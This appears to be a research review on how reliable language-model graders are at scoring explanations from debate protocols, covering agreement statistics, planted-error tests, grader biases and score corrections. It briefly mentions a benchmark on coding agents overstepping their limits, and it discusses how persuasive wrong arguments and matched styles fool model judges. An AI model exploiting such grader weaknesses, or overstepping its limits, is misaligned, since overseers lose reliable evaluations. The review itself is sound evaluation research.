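Pearson's r measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, with 1 as a perfect fit. It ignores any constant difference between them, so a grader that scored every solution 18 points higher than the experts did would have an r of 1 but would still pass many solutions that the experts failed.

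Cohen's kappa, which Rahman and colleagues also used, corrects for chance agreement. For pass-or-fail decisions, the chance agreement is

$$p_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b),$$

where $a$ is the share that the grader passes and $b$ the share that people pass. If both pass half of the solutions, $p_e$ is 0.5, so a kappa of 0.60 means that they agree on 80% of solutions and a kappa of 0.40 means 70%. With only 15 solutions by models, the difference between those two levels is one or two solutions.

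The last row of the table comes from a replacement test, which leaves out one expert at a time and compares how close the grader's scores and the missing expert's scores are to those of the remaining experts. The grader gets an allowance of 15 percentage points because a model is cheaper than an expert. To pass, it needs a statistically significant result for at least half of the experts. It reached significance for three of the five experts on the solutions by people, although the 95% interval for that share runs from 15% to 95%, and for none on the solutions by models. There were half as many solutions by models, which makes significance harder to reach, so the zero exaggerates the drop. Still, the grader was at least as close as the missing expert 62% of the time on the solutions by people and only 41% of the time on those by models.

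The experts don't seem to have found the models' solutions harder to grade, since they agreed with each other about as well on these as on unaided human work. All six graders that Nagl and colleagues tried also did worse in the replacement test on the models' solutions, so the problem isn't specific to GPT-5.4-mini. The samples are small, but the result matters for debate because models write all of the explanations there. A grader validated on human writing could look more reliable than it will be in use.

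Scores depended heavily on the grader. On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the models' solutions 18 points higher than the experts did, and the other solutions 7 points higher. GPT-5.4-mini's average was within half a point of the experts' on both. But on the models' solutions, its differences from the experts varied much more, with a standard deviation of 16 points compared with Gemini's 8. Because Gemini was too generous by a fairly constant amount, its scores are misleading when judged against a pass mark, but less so when used for ranking.

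Ranking 12 AI systems by their average scores gave almost the same order with each of the other five graders as with GPT-5.4-mini (Spearman correlations of 0.92 to 0.97). Averages over many solutions can therefore be useful even when a single grade isn't. They could help compare two debate protocols, but only if the grader's scores aren't biased toward either one.

A model grader can be more lenient than experts, mainly towards weak work. In *GTBench* (2026), experts and a model graded proofs in graph theory. The model grader passed 82% of GPT-5's proofs and the experts passed 81%. For Mistral Large 3, the model grader passed 27% and the experts 12%, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 36% and 21%. GPT-5's lead over Mistral was therefore 55 points under the model grader and 69 under the experts. This kind of leniency will make a good protocol's advantage look smaller than it is.

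### How much agreement to expect

Experts can give the same work very different grades. In the law study, the highest and lowest of the three expert grades for a solution were 24 points apart on average. Nagl and colleagues also cite an experiment by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' exams, and the marks for one exam spanned 6.5 points on average on a 0 to 18 scale. A model grader can't match individual experts much better than they match each other, so its kappa is hard to interpret without the kappa between people.

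In *BLUEX v2* (2026), two reviewers of answers to Brazilian university entrance exams agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.82, while the model grader reached 0.69 with one reviewer and 0.64 with the other. Most of the grader's mistakes were false acceptances. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), graders' kappas with the combined labels of five experts were 0.77 to 0.84, within the range of agreement between pairs of experts. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) reports lower kappas, at most about 0.4, between models and a legal expert who judged whether extracts from a case justified its classification. These values are uncertain because the comparison used only 30 documents.

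Much of this variation seems to depend on what the grader has to decide. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) tests agents that explain what a part of a neural network does. Graders agreed well with people about the agents' final outputs (kappas of 0.75 and 0.86), but less well about whether an agent's plan for checking its explanation was sound (0.48). People also agreed less with each other about the plans. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), 12 people and several model judges assessed 24 explanations of software failures. They mostly agreed on whether an explanation gave the cause and a useful action, and agreed less on whether it was brief enough. Graders tend to do better on definite questions, such as whether an explanation names the fraction in Ana's solution, than on much less definite ones, such as whether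 a debater weighed the evidence properly.

Kappa can also be low when almost all explanations are good, even if the grader and people usually agree. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests whether coding agents overstep their limits, reports kappas near or below zero for some graders despite high raw agreement, because violations were rare. Suppose people reject 5 of 100 explanations and the grader rejects 5 different ones. They agree on 90, but the chance agreement is 0.905, so kappa is about −0.05. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* treats such values as a distortion caused by the skewed labels. But a grader of explanations is meant to catch bad ones, and this one missed all five, so its low kappa is a fair warning. Publishing the numbers of false acceptances and false rejections would make the problem obvious.

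A single agreement figure can also hide a grader's mistakes when some scores are too high and others too low, because the errors partly cancel out in an average. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) compares human and model ratings of how faithfully a response interprets what a person said. The grader marked down inferences that people considered sound because the source didn't state them outright. It also gave top marks to responses that repeated the source's topic and added almost no interpretation. Errors like these would reward explanations that repeat the source over ones that draw sound inferences from it.

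### Planting an error in sound reasoning

Mittal and Arike planted the errors themselves to avoid human disagreement about the explanations. They started from PRM800K, a collection of model-written solutions to competition maths problems, with human labels on every step. They kept 450 solutions, or "chains", that had at least five steps, all of them correct and useful. The median chain had 13 steps.

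To create a broken chain, they chose one step between 30% and 90% of the way through. A language model read this step and the one before it, then rewrote the chosen step so that it looked plausible but no longer followed. For example, "Add 19x" might become "subtract 19x", and in one case "5! = 120" became "4! = 24", which is true but useless in a solution that needs 5!. All other steps stayed the same.

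The three graders, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini, took two tests with these chains. In the one-step test, a grader read the chain up to the chosen step and decided whether that step followed. In the whole-chain test, it read the whole chain and had to give the number of the broken step or report that there was none. The researchers repeated both tests with the original chains to count false alarms. All figures are percentages.

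| Grader | One step: broken steps caught | One step: sound steps flagged | Whole chain: broken chains flagged | Whole chain: exact step found | Whole chain: perfect chains flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7 | 11.4 | 89.3 | 57.6 | 54.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7 | 29.6 | 88.4 | 55.8 | 49.3 |
| o4-mini | 92.0 | 10.4 | 94.2 | 68.0 | 40.4 |

DeepSeek caught the most broken steps in the one-step test, but it was the wrong grader to pick because it also flagged almost three times as many sound steps as o4-mini did.

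The whole-chain results are more worrying, because graders usually read whole explanations. Even o4-mini flagged 40% of the perfect chains. If 20 of 100 explanations contained a broken step, then at these rates o4-mini would flag about 19 of those 20 and 32 of the 80 sound ones, so most of its warnings would be false.

This is more consistent with the one-step results than it looks. A grader that wrongly flagged each sound step 10.4% of the time, independently, would raise at least one false alarm in about 76% of 13-step chains. o4-mini raised fewer than that when it saw the whole chain. But if one flagged step is enough to fail an explanation, false rejections will become more common as explanations get longer, and debate tends to make them longer.

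The graders found the exact step containing the planted error in 56% to 68% of the broken chains. When they reported an error, they pointed to a step within two of the planted one 76% to 81% of the time, and on average they pointed too early. That may be close enough to direct a person to the right part of an argument, but it doesn't establish that the grader identified what was wrong, since it may have flagged a sound step nearby.

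Some planted errors were also harder to catch than others. The steps where o4-mini missed the error contained far fewer mathematical symbols than the steps where it caught one. A flipped sign is easy to check against the previous line, but a faulty inference can still sound reasonable when it is written in ordinary words, as most explanations in a debate are.

### Missing steps

To test completeness, Mittal and Arike randomly deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the steps in the middle part of each chain and asked the graders to score what was left on a scale from 0 to 4. At 70%, a chain of 13 steps loses six. The reference scores in the last column come from GPT-4.1, which in this role also saw the original chain and the deleted steps.

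| Middle steps removed | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 | 3.47 |
| 30% | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 | 3.06 |
| 50% | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 | 2.44 |
| 70% | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 | 2.17 |

All three graders gave higher scores than the reference at every level. With 70% of the middle steps removed, more than half of each grader's scores were still 3 or 4. The graders were also poor at telling which chains were most damaged, as their Spearman correlations with the reference scores at that level were only 0.15 to 0.33.

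Since GPT-4.1 is also one of the graders under test, its reference scores are a weak standard for judging the others. They don't obviously favour GPT-4.1, as o4-mini's scores were closer to them at every level than GPT-4.1's own. But a model given a list of deleted steps might grade too harshly, and some deleted steps may have been so routine that a reader wouldn't miss them. It is safer to compare GPT-4.1's scores with and without the list. It gave the most damaged chains 2.95 when given only the remaining steps and 2.17 when given the list of deleted steps. A grader with nothing to compare an explanation with will often miss a gap, whatever the correct score is.

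The planted errors have limits too. Later steps usually build on a real mistake, but here they still followed from the original, correct step, so they could contradict the planted error and reveal it. That would make the whole-chain test easier than real grading. Each task also had only one prompt, and a better one might have reduced the false alarms. The benchmark has no human scores for comparison either. In a rather different setting, *HelpMeOut* (2026) has people and models watch for errors in household tasks. People raised an alarm in 17% of error-free episodes, while larger models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning switched on, did so in 30% to 77%.

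### Newer models and better references

The graders in C2-Faith date from 2025, and at least one newer model has done much better on a similar task. Theron needed a grader to find the first mistake in thousands of maths solutions, and tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 200 solutions in which people had already located any errors. Claude found the exact step in 85 of the 100 faulty solutions and passed 97 of the 100 sound ones, a false-alarm rate of 3% compared with 40% in C2-Faith.

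Claude's better results may not be due to the model alone. Claude also had a reference solution and the correct final answer, which the C2-Faith graders did not, and the errors were different. Theron then checked 30 of Claude's gradings by hand, without seeing its answers first, and agreed on the exact step in 28. All 30 solutions had wrong final answers, so the answer alone was enough to show that there was a mistake somewhere. In the main experiment, Claude also reported mistakes in 231 solutions that reached the right answer. The hand check did not include any of these, although they are the cases most like a right verdict with a wrong reason.

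*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on harder material and scored their reasons separately from their verdicts. Experts marked the fatal errors and harmless slips in 888 model-written proofs of university-level theorems. The tested models then had to decide whether each proof was valid and explain why. The last column counts only the rejections whose reasons matched the experts' account.

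| Model | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Invalid proofs rejected (%) | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 38.7 | 32.0 |

When GPT-5.5 correctly rejected an invalid proof, its reasons were wrong or incomplete about a quarter of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected about half as many invalid proofs as GPT-5.5, but its reasons were right 92% of the time. GPT-5.5 also rejected many valid proofs, nearly always because it treated a harmless omission or choice of notation as a serious error. These models date from mid-2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer ones since, so these rates may be out of date.

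Kong and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, the model in the table's last row, to decide whether the reasons matched. Working alone, it rejected only 39% of the invalid proofs, but when it graded with the experts' account, it agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. This is strong evidence for reference matching, because the model was the same and the main difference was the reference. The result therefore also depends on somebody having found the error first.

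A reference that gives only the location of an error is less helpful. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tests 15 models on pairs of medical notes, one with an error and one without. The models often declared both notes faulty. On one dataset, they cited the relevant sentence in both notes in an average of 38% of those pairs, even though the sentence was correct in one of them. Anyone who saw only the faulty note would have credited the model with the right verdict and the right sentence, when it couldn't tell the faulty version from the correct one.

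The question a grader has to answer can matter as much as the reference. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examines explanations given when a system denies a request for several reasons at once. Suppose a library refuses to lend someone a book because they have an unpaid fine and an expired card. "You have an unpaid fine" is true, but paying the fine alone won't get them the book. In the experiment, an exact check could determine whether changing the facts an explanation names would reverse the decision.

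Three model judges each rated 2,800 such explanations. When asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings barely separated the explanations that would work from those that wouldn't, with AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.62, and they were no better at tracking whether an explanation was faithful to the decision. When the judges were asked instead whether acting on the explanation would work, the AUROC was 0.97 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.92 for Gemma-4-31B, but only 0.67 for Qwen3.8-27B. The exact check was needed to tell which of the three to trust.

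Changing the question in the same way would help with the problem about Ana's ribbon. The second reviewer's complaint is true. But if a grader is asked whether adding a purpose would make the problem follow the user's instructions, it has to check those instructions, where it can find the rule about whole numbers.

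## What biases a grader's score

A grader that makes mistakes can still compare two debate protocols fairly if it makes the same mistakes on both. Suppose competitive and collaborative debate each produce 100 explanations, of which 50 are right, and the grader passes all the right ones. If it also passes 10 of the 50 wrong ones from each protocol, both score 60%, which is too high but favors neither. If it passes 10 wrong ones from competitive debate and 20 from collaborative debate, collaborative debate leads by 10 points even though both produced the same number of right explanations. Which protocol a bias favors therefore matters as much as how large the bias is. Researchers have mostly measured these biases in judges of answers or summaries, so we have to infer how they affect the grading of explanations of errors.

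### Persuasive and confident wording

Persuasive arguments can make a judge more or less accurate, depending on whether anyone argues against them. Khan and colleagues compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. They ran each consultancy once for the right answer and once for the wrong one, so a judge that learned nothing would score 50%. Model judges scored 54% after consultancy and 76% after debate, while human judges scored 78% and 88%.

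To make the arguments more persuasive, Khan and colleagues sampled up to 16 versions and kept the one that another model rated most convincing. This made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate with consultants, because the selection helped consultants defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones. The researchers suggest that training had already made the models good at arguing for correct answers, which left more room to improve at arguing for incorrect ones.

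A grader that reads a single explanation is in much the same position as the consultancy judge. If a reviewer insists that Ana's problem is "fundamentally incomplete" without a purpose for the ribbon, nobody replies that the user never required one. A grader that reads the whole transcript of a competitive debate would probably see that reply. But Khan and colleagues measured only answers, and their judges couldn't read the story, whereas a grader can normally read the answer under review and check the complaint.

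*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested whether a summary's wording affects a judge's verdict independently of its content. Five open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compared two summaries of the same document. The researchers either rewrote one summary in a more assertive tone without changing its facts or padded it with redundant text. They also tried three prompts. The first asked for a verdict and a brief explanation, and the second added four criteria: accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The third, "Proof-Before-Preference", made the judge write notes on each criterion with supporting quotations, then score the summaries using only those notes, which it could no longer edit.

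| Prompt | Verdicts moved by a confident tone | Verdicts moved by padding | Verdicts revised after a label correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 4 to 11 points | 4 to 11 points | 76% to 85% |
| Criteria | 8 to 14 points | 9 to 14 points | 76% to 82% |
| Evidence first | 0 to 2 points | 0 to 2 points | 5% to 22% |

The ranges cover the five judges. Giving them criteria made them more susceptible to tone, perhaps because an assertive summary earned extra credit for fluency. Chehbouni and colleagues describe a wider problem consistent with this, in which model judges often apply their own reading of a criterion and mix up separate qualities such as fluency and relevance. Writing down the evidence first nearly removed the effect of tone. However, the judges were small models and the paper gives no confidence intervals, so the exact figures may not carry over to stronger graders.

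The effect of length on scores is harder to interpret when the extra text isn't just padding. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that model judges gave longer answers higher scores, but the association almost disappeared once they accounted for human scores of the same answers. The longer answers may have been better. But people may also be biased toward longer answers, in which case adjusting for human scores would hide the same bias in the models.

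A grader's bias toward a confident tone should favour competitive explanations, since competitive debaters made more overconfident claims in Chen and colleagues' transcripts. Collaborative debaters are at a further disadvantage because their prompt requires them to admit a possible flaw. Tapwal and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee and others in which model judges penalised expressions of uncertainty but people did not. A model judge might therefore give less credit to a reviewer that correctly names the fraction in Ana's solution but adds "unless the user meant the question only".

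### Credit for measured, well-quoted text

Other features of collaborative text could earn it too much credit. Chen and colleagues tell collaborative debaters to write in a "scholarly, concise, evidence-first" tone and mark each check as a pass or a fail. The prompt also lists what the judge will value, including decisive tests, verified quotations and a willingness to adopt the opponent's valid points. A grader with a rubric for use of evidence would look for much the same things, so it might give a high score to a reviewer that accurately quotes the rule about whole numbers and then complains about the ribbon's purpose.

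Style could favour either debate or collaboration, depending on the rubric. A rubric that rewards clarity and conviction would probably help competitive debaters, and one that rewards evidence and balance would help collaborative ones. Reference matching should reduce both effects, because the grader only decides whether two explanations describe the same error.

Chen and colleagues tell the debate judge to keep a "scholarly yet assertive" tone, even after a collaborative debate. The two protocols may therefore look much more alike to a grader that reads only the debate judge's explanation.

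Chen and colleagues could estimate how much the style contributes by also grading the explanations from their stripped-down version of collaborative debate, which had no quotation checks, stated confidence or admitted flaws.

They also argue that collaborative transcripts are balanced, because swapping the roles of GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 changed the competitive F2 score by 23 points but the collaborative score by only 0.03. The contrast is smaller in the repeated runs. Averaged over ten seeds, competitive debate scored 62.1 with GPT-4o-mini as judge and 71.0 with Llama 3.1, a gap of about 9 points, while the collaborative gap was still under half a point.

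Part of that stability comes from a rule in collaborative debate, not from balanced writing. Collaborative debate skips the judge when the debaters' first verdicts match, so if the debaters usually agree at the start, changing the judge can't affect most verdicts. Competitive debate normally sends every case to the judge. When Chen and colleagues gave it the same rule, it improved but still scored below collaborative debate. These results concern verdicts, so they are only indirect evidence about how a grader would treat the explanations.

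### Knowing the verdict or the source

A grader that knows whether the verdict was right or which system wrote the explanation could base its score on that and look for reasons afterwards. Tapwal and colleagues call this rationalisation bias. To test for it, they had one model write two paraphrases of the same summary and attached labels suggesting that one came from a language model and the other from an older summarisation program. The judges saw no labels, true labels, swapped labels or a credible but meaningless badge. In a fifth condition, they first saw swapped labels and then learned the true ones.

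The last column of the table shows how often judges changed their verdict after this correction, although the summaries stayed the same. With the direct prompt, they did so in about four out of five cases. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because the two summaries were nearly equivalent and the direct prompt almost never led to a tie, so many of the first verdicts must have been close to arbitrary. Judges were also never asked to answer again without new labels, so some of the revisions may be a reaction to being asked twice. When judges with the direct prompt saw swapped labels from the start, their verdicts hardly moved towards the summary that the labels favoured.

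The evidence-first prompt still did much better, and committing to the evidence seems to have helped in its own right. The prompt produced ties in 82% to 94% of unlabelled comparisons, which may have left judges with less to revise. But the criteria prompt also produced ties in 71% to 84%, and judges using it revised their verdicts almost as often as those using the direct prompt.

Tapwal and colleagues also examined whether the judges rewrote their explanations when their verdicts stayed the same. They define the distance between two explanations as

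$$\delta(x, y) = \frac{1 - \cos(x, y)}{2},$$

where the cosine compares numerical representations of the two texts. They report an average of 0.75 to 0.81 and conclude that the judges rewrote their explanations substantially. But a distance of 0.75 requires a cosine of −0.5, which would be very strange for two explanations of the same choice between the same summaries. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, which the paper also defines. Some rewriting is expected whenever a prompt changes, too.

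Another measure in the paper counts an explanation as following the label if its text is closer to a description of the favoured label than to a description of the other label. The highest rate for any judge was about 43%, but it's hard to tell whether that is high without knowing how often this happens when there are no labels. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that irrelevant information can change a judge's verdict than that the judge then invents reasons to fit it.

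Telling a grader that a verdict is correct would probably favor collaborative debate if the alignment rate covers all faulty answers, because collaborative debate flagged more of them. If the rate covers only correct verdicts, both protocols would benefit equally. Labels such as "collaborative" could also bias the grader. Removing them may not be enough, since a list of passes and fails or an admitted flaw can still reveal the protocol.

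An evidence-first prompt would be easy to adapt for reference matching. The grader would copy the sentence that names the fault and the corresponding sentence from the reference before giving a score. For the complaint about the ribbon's purpose, it would find nothing to copy from the reference. Tapwal and colleagues tested the method on summaries, so how well it works for explanations of errors is still unknown.

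### A model's preference for its own text

Model judges sometimes give higher scores to text that they wrote themselves. Measuring this preference is difficult because the text may really be better. Comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with its scores for other models' answers can mistake quality for bias. Comparing its scores with human ones can mistake general leniency for bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues deal with both problems in one regression:

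$$\tilde S = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,\text{own} + \lambda_{F(j)}\,\text{family} + \eta_d + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\tilde S$ is the score from judge $j$, and $S$ is the average human score for the same answer. The term $\delta_j$ is the judge's general leniency, and $\beta_j$ is how strongly its scores follow the human ones. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, while "family" is 1 if a different model from the judge's family wrote it. So $\gamma_j$ measures self-bias, and $\lambda_{F(j)}$ measures family bias. The remaining terms are a constant $\alpha$, an adjustment $\eta_d$ for each criterion and an error term.

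In the paper's simulated example, $\beta_j$ is 0.8, $\gamma_j$ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. If the human score is 0.5, the judge gives 0.4 to another model's answer and 0.65 to its own.

Nine models answered 596 prompts, and each model judged all the answers. Three people also scored every answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B was harsher on its own answers. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families. The effects were small, but a difference of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 mattered when comparing GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

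These estimates depend on the human scores being accurate. If the scores miss real differences in quality, the regression can count a judge's justified preference for its own better answers as self-bias. The raters' Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement beyond chance, averaged only 0.28, although all three gave the same score in 81% of cases. The researchers got similar results when they replaced the human scores with scores from models outside the judge's family. That makes random human error a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out quality differences that both people and models overlook.

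The graders in this experiment did not assess explanations of errors, and the closest criterion they used was logical correctness. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed more self-bias on it than on most other criteria. Mistral Large favoured its own text more when judging faithfulness to the source. An overall average can therefore understate the bias on the most relevant criterion.

Self-preference should mostly cancel out when the same models write both the competitive and the collaborative explanations. It is a bigger risk when comparing different pairs of debaters, or a debate with a single model. For example, GPT-4o-mini might grade a debate higher if it wrote the final explanation itself than if Llama 3.1 did.

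Self-preference may not cancel out if it depends on how familiar the wording is. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) mentions later research that links self-preference to how familiar a text is to the judge, not only to which model wrote it. The two protocols produce quite different prose, and a given grader may find one kind more familiar. Choosing a grader from a third model family avoids the most direct form of self-preference but doesn't make its mistakes independent of the debaters'.

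### Mistakes that models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs drawn from 71 models agreed about 60% of the time when both were wrong. Random choices among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time. On another set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies.

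The same thing can happen when a grader has to find the error itself. Suppose debaters give wrong reasons for 40 faulty answers, and the grader would also misdiagnose 20 of these. If it makes the same mistake as the debaters in 60% of those 20, it passes 12 wrong explanations. If it does so in only a third, it passes about 7. The real numbers could be very different, because a written explanation can go wrong in far more than three ways.

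Kim, Garg and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, which is more like grading. The models' ratings tended to differ from the human ratings in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from errors in the human ratings. If a person rates one résumé too low, every model that rates it correctly will seem too generous.

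*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that language models grading against rubrics often repeated the confident errors of Jev, a model that gives a probability for each permitted score but writes no text. The researchers took the 12 scores that Jev was most confident about but that disagreed with the human label from each of seven sets of material, which included essays, chatbot replies and dialogue. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash repeated Jev's error in 242 of 252 judgements (96%). The researchers expected 50%, based on how often each judge made the same kind of error elsewhere.

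Neither more reasoning effort nor a more expensive model from each company helped. Combining the judges into a jury gave no clear improvement over the best single judge. This is a serious problem for anyone who plans to use a panel of graders or trust a score because several models agree on it.

However, some of Jev's errors may not have been errors. In the sets with several human raters, 62 of its 72 most confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed, so the models may sometimes have agreed on a reasonable minority view. But the pattern also appeared on items where the raters were unanimous. Across all of Jev's errors, the excess was smaller but still 19 to 34 points in six of the seven sets.

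A grader with no reference would probably favour collaborative debate because it would share some of the debaters' mistakes. A wrong reason can survive a collaborative debate if it convinces both debaters, and it is then likely to convince another model too. If the debaters give the same verdict at the start, nobody challenges their reasons. In a competitive debate, one debater has to object, so a grader that reads the transcript at least sees an alternative. This is an inference from multiple-choice answers, ratings and rubric scores, as neither team graded explanations from debates.

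### Graders that can't solve the task

Even a grader with no bias will make mistakes when the task is too hard for it. In the multiple-choice experiment, Kim, Garg and colleagues used some models as judges by treating their answers as correct. The judges overestimated models that were less accurate than themselves. They underestimated more accurate models because a judge that gets a question wrong also marks the correct answer wrong.

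A weak grader may therefore reject the best explanations. If a reviewer finds a subtle error that the grader overlooks, the grader may conclude that the reviewer invented it. A protocol that finds more of these errors would then lose credit for finding them. Collaborative debate identified slightly more of the annotators' mistakes than competitive debate, so it may have been slightly more vulnerable to this bias.

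*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports results from a difficult legal exam, the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Polish model scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examiners expected more than 90%. When a language model graded exam answers, its grades differed substantially from the examiners'. Lack of legal knowledge is a plausible cause, but the comparison doesn't rule out others, such as a difference in how strictly the model and the examiners graded.

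A more direct test is to have graders judge answers to questions they can and can't answer themselves. The *No Free Labels* dataset records whether people judged models' answers correct, including answers to finance questions. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the research, the dataset has 1,200 labelled answers, and model judges did poorly on questions they couldn't answer. Human-written references greatly improved their agreement with people and reduced self-preference. This fits the *AdvancedMathBench* result, where a model that missed most invalid proofs could still match reasons accurately once it had the experts' account.

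If a model writes the reference, the reference may contain the same error as the debaters' explanation, and the grader will count the match as a success. A human expert can be wrong too, but is less likely to make the same mistakes as the models.

Giving a grader the relevant text also helps it judge whether an explanation agrees with that text. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 and human raters scored a university policy assistant's answers from 0 to 2. GPT-5.4 received the policy text that the assistant had retrieved. It gave an average score of 1.67 for whether answers were grounded in that text, compared with 1.63 from the human raters. For correctness, the averages were 1.44 and 1.24. Agreement on individual answers, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that allows for near misses, was 0.40 for grounding and 0.14 for correctness. Even on grounding, there was plenty of disagreement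 about individual answers despite the nearly identical averages.

That pattern would favour collaborative explanations if the grader relied on the source text alone. Collaborative debaters quote the requirements more often, and a grader can easily check that a quotation is accurate, but it is harder to decide whether the solution broke the quoted requirement. A reference explanation helps with this decision only if it states the error. For Ana's problem, "The solution contains a fraction, although the user allowed only whole numbers" would give a weak grader enough information to reject the complaint about the ribbon's purpose, however carefully the reviewer quoted the instructions.

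## Correcting scores for the grader's mistakes

Researchers who know how often a grader makes each kind of mistake can work backwards from its score to the true alignment rate. Let $p$ be the true share of right explanations, $a$ the false acceptance rate (the share of wrong explanations that the grader passes) and $b$ the false rejection rate (the share of right explanations that it fails). The grader then reports the rate

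$$q = p(1-b) + (1-p)a.$$

This is the same as $q = a + p(1-a-b)$, and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q-a}{1-a-b}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. With o4-mini's error rates on whole chains in C2-Faith, about 6% for false acceptance and 40% for false rejection, a protocol whose explanations were right 60% of the time would get an uncorrected alignment rate of 38%.

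Raw scores can also be too high. In an example by Lee and colleagues, a judge passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. Its raw score is too high when fewer than 75% of the answers are right and too low when more are.

Statisticians call the denominator, $1-a-b$, Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes right and wrong explanations equally often. At 0, the score carries no information about $p$, and the correction fails because it divides by zero, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out. Small positive values of J magnify errors in $q$. If J is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in $q$ becomes ten points in the corrected rate.

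### Comparing two protocols

If the grader has the same error rates on both protocols, the reported gap between them is

$$q_A - q_B = (1-a-b)(p_A - p_B).$$

As long as $a + b$ is below 1, the grader's errors shrink the measured gap between two protocols, but the better one still scores higher. With o4-mini's error rates, a true lead of 10 points would appear as about 5.

Unequal error rates can reverse the order. In this example, the grader treats right explanations the same way but is more easily fooled by protocol B's wrong ones:

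| | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|
| Right explanations | 50% | 45% |
| Right explanations that the grader passes | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong explanations that the grader passes | 10% | 25% |
| Calculation | 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.10 | 0.45 × 0.90 + 0.55 × 0.25 |
| Reported alignment rate | 50.0% | 54.3% |

The grader scores B about 4 points higher even though B is actually 5 points worse. B comes out ahead whenever the grader passes more than about 17% of its wrong explanations, which could easily happen if the grader favors B's style or makes the same mistakes as B's debaters. Grading more explanations doesn't fix this. With 5,000 from each protocol, the grader would put B ahead by 4.3 points with a margin of error of 2.0, so the wrong conclusion would look strongly supported.

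Correcting both scores with the same error rates doesn't help either. If the researchers measured the grader's mistakes only on A and used those rates for both protocols, B's corrected score would be 55.3% and its false lead over A would grow to 5.3 points. A shared correction divides the reported gap by a number between 0 and 1, so it can enlarge the gap but never reverse it. With B's own false acceptance rate, B's corrected score is (0.5425 − 0.25) / 0.65 = 45%, which is its true score. Researchers therefore have to measure the error rates separately for each protocol.

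*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal like this in real data. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. Two model judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Both judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Mistral Large's J, for example, was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Applying the same correction to both models increased Qwen's false lead to 33.0 points with one judge and 21.8 with the other. Correcting each model's scores separately removed the false certainty, but with Mistral Large the 95% interval for Gemma's lead ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points, too wide to show which model was more accurate.

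Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, with a confidence interval for the difference. A clear difference is a good reason to reject a shared correction, but failing to find one doesn't justify using it. On maths questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the intervals for the difference in J included zero. The shared correction still gave Qwen a lead of 5.7 to 8.9 points, with intervals that excluded zero.

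### Correcting a large sample with a small one

Researchers can also correct a score without estimating $a$ and $b$. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines a large set of predictions with a small set of trusted measurements. In this setting, a model grades a large number of explanations from one protocol, and then people and the model both grade a smaller random sample from the same protocol. The model's average score on that sample minus the people's average estimates how much the model overscores. Researchers subtract this difference from the model's average on the large set.

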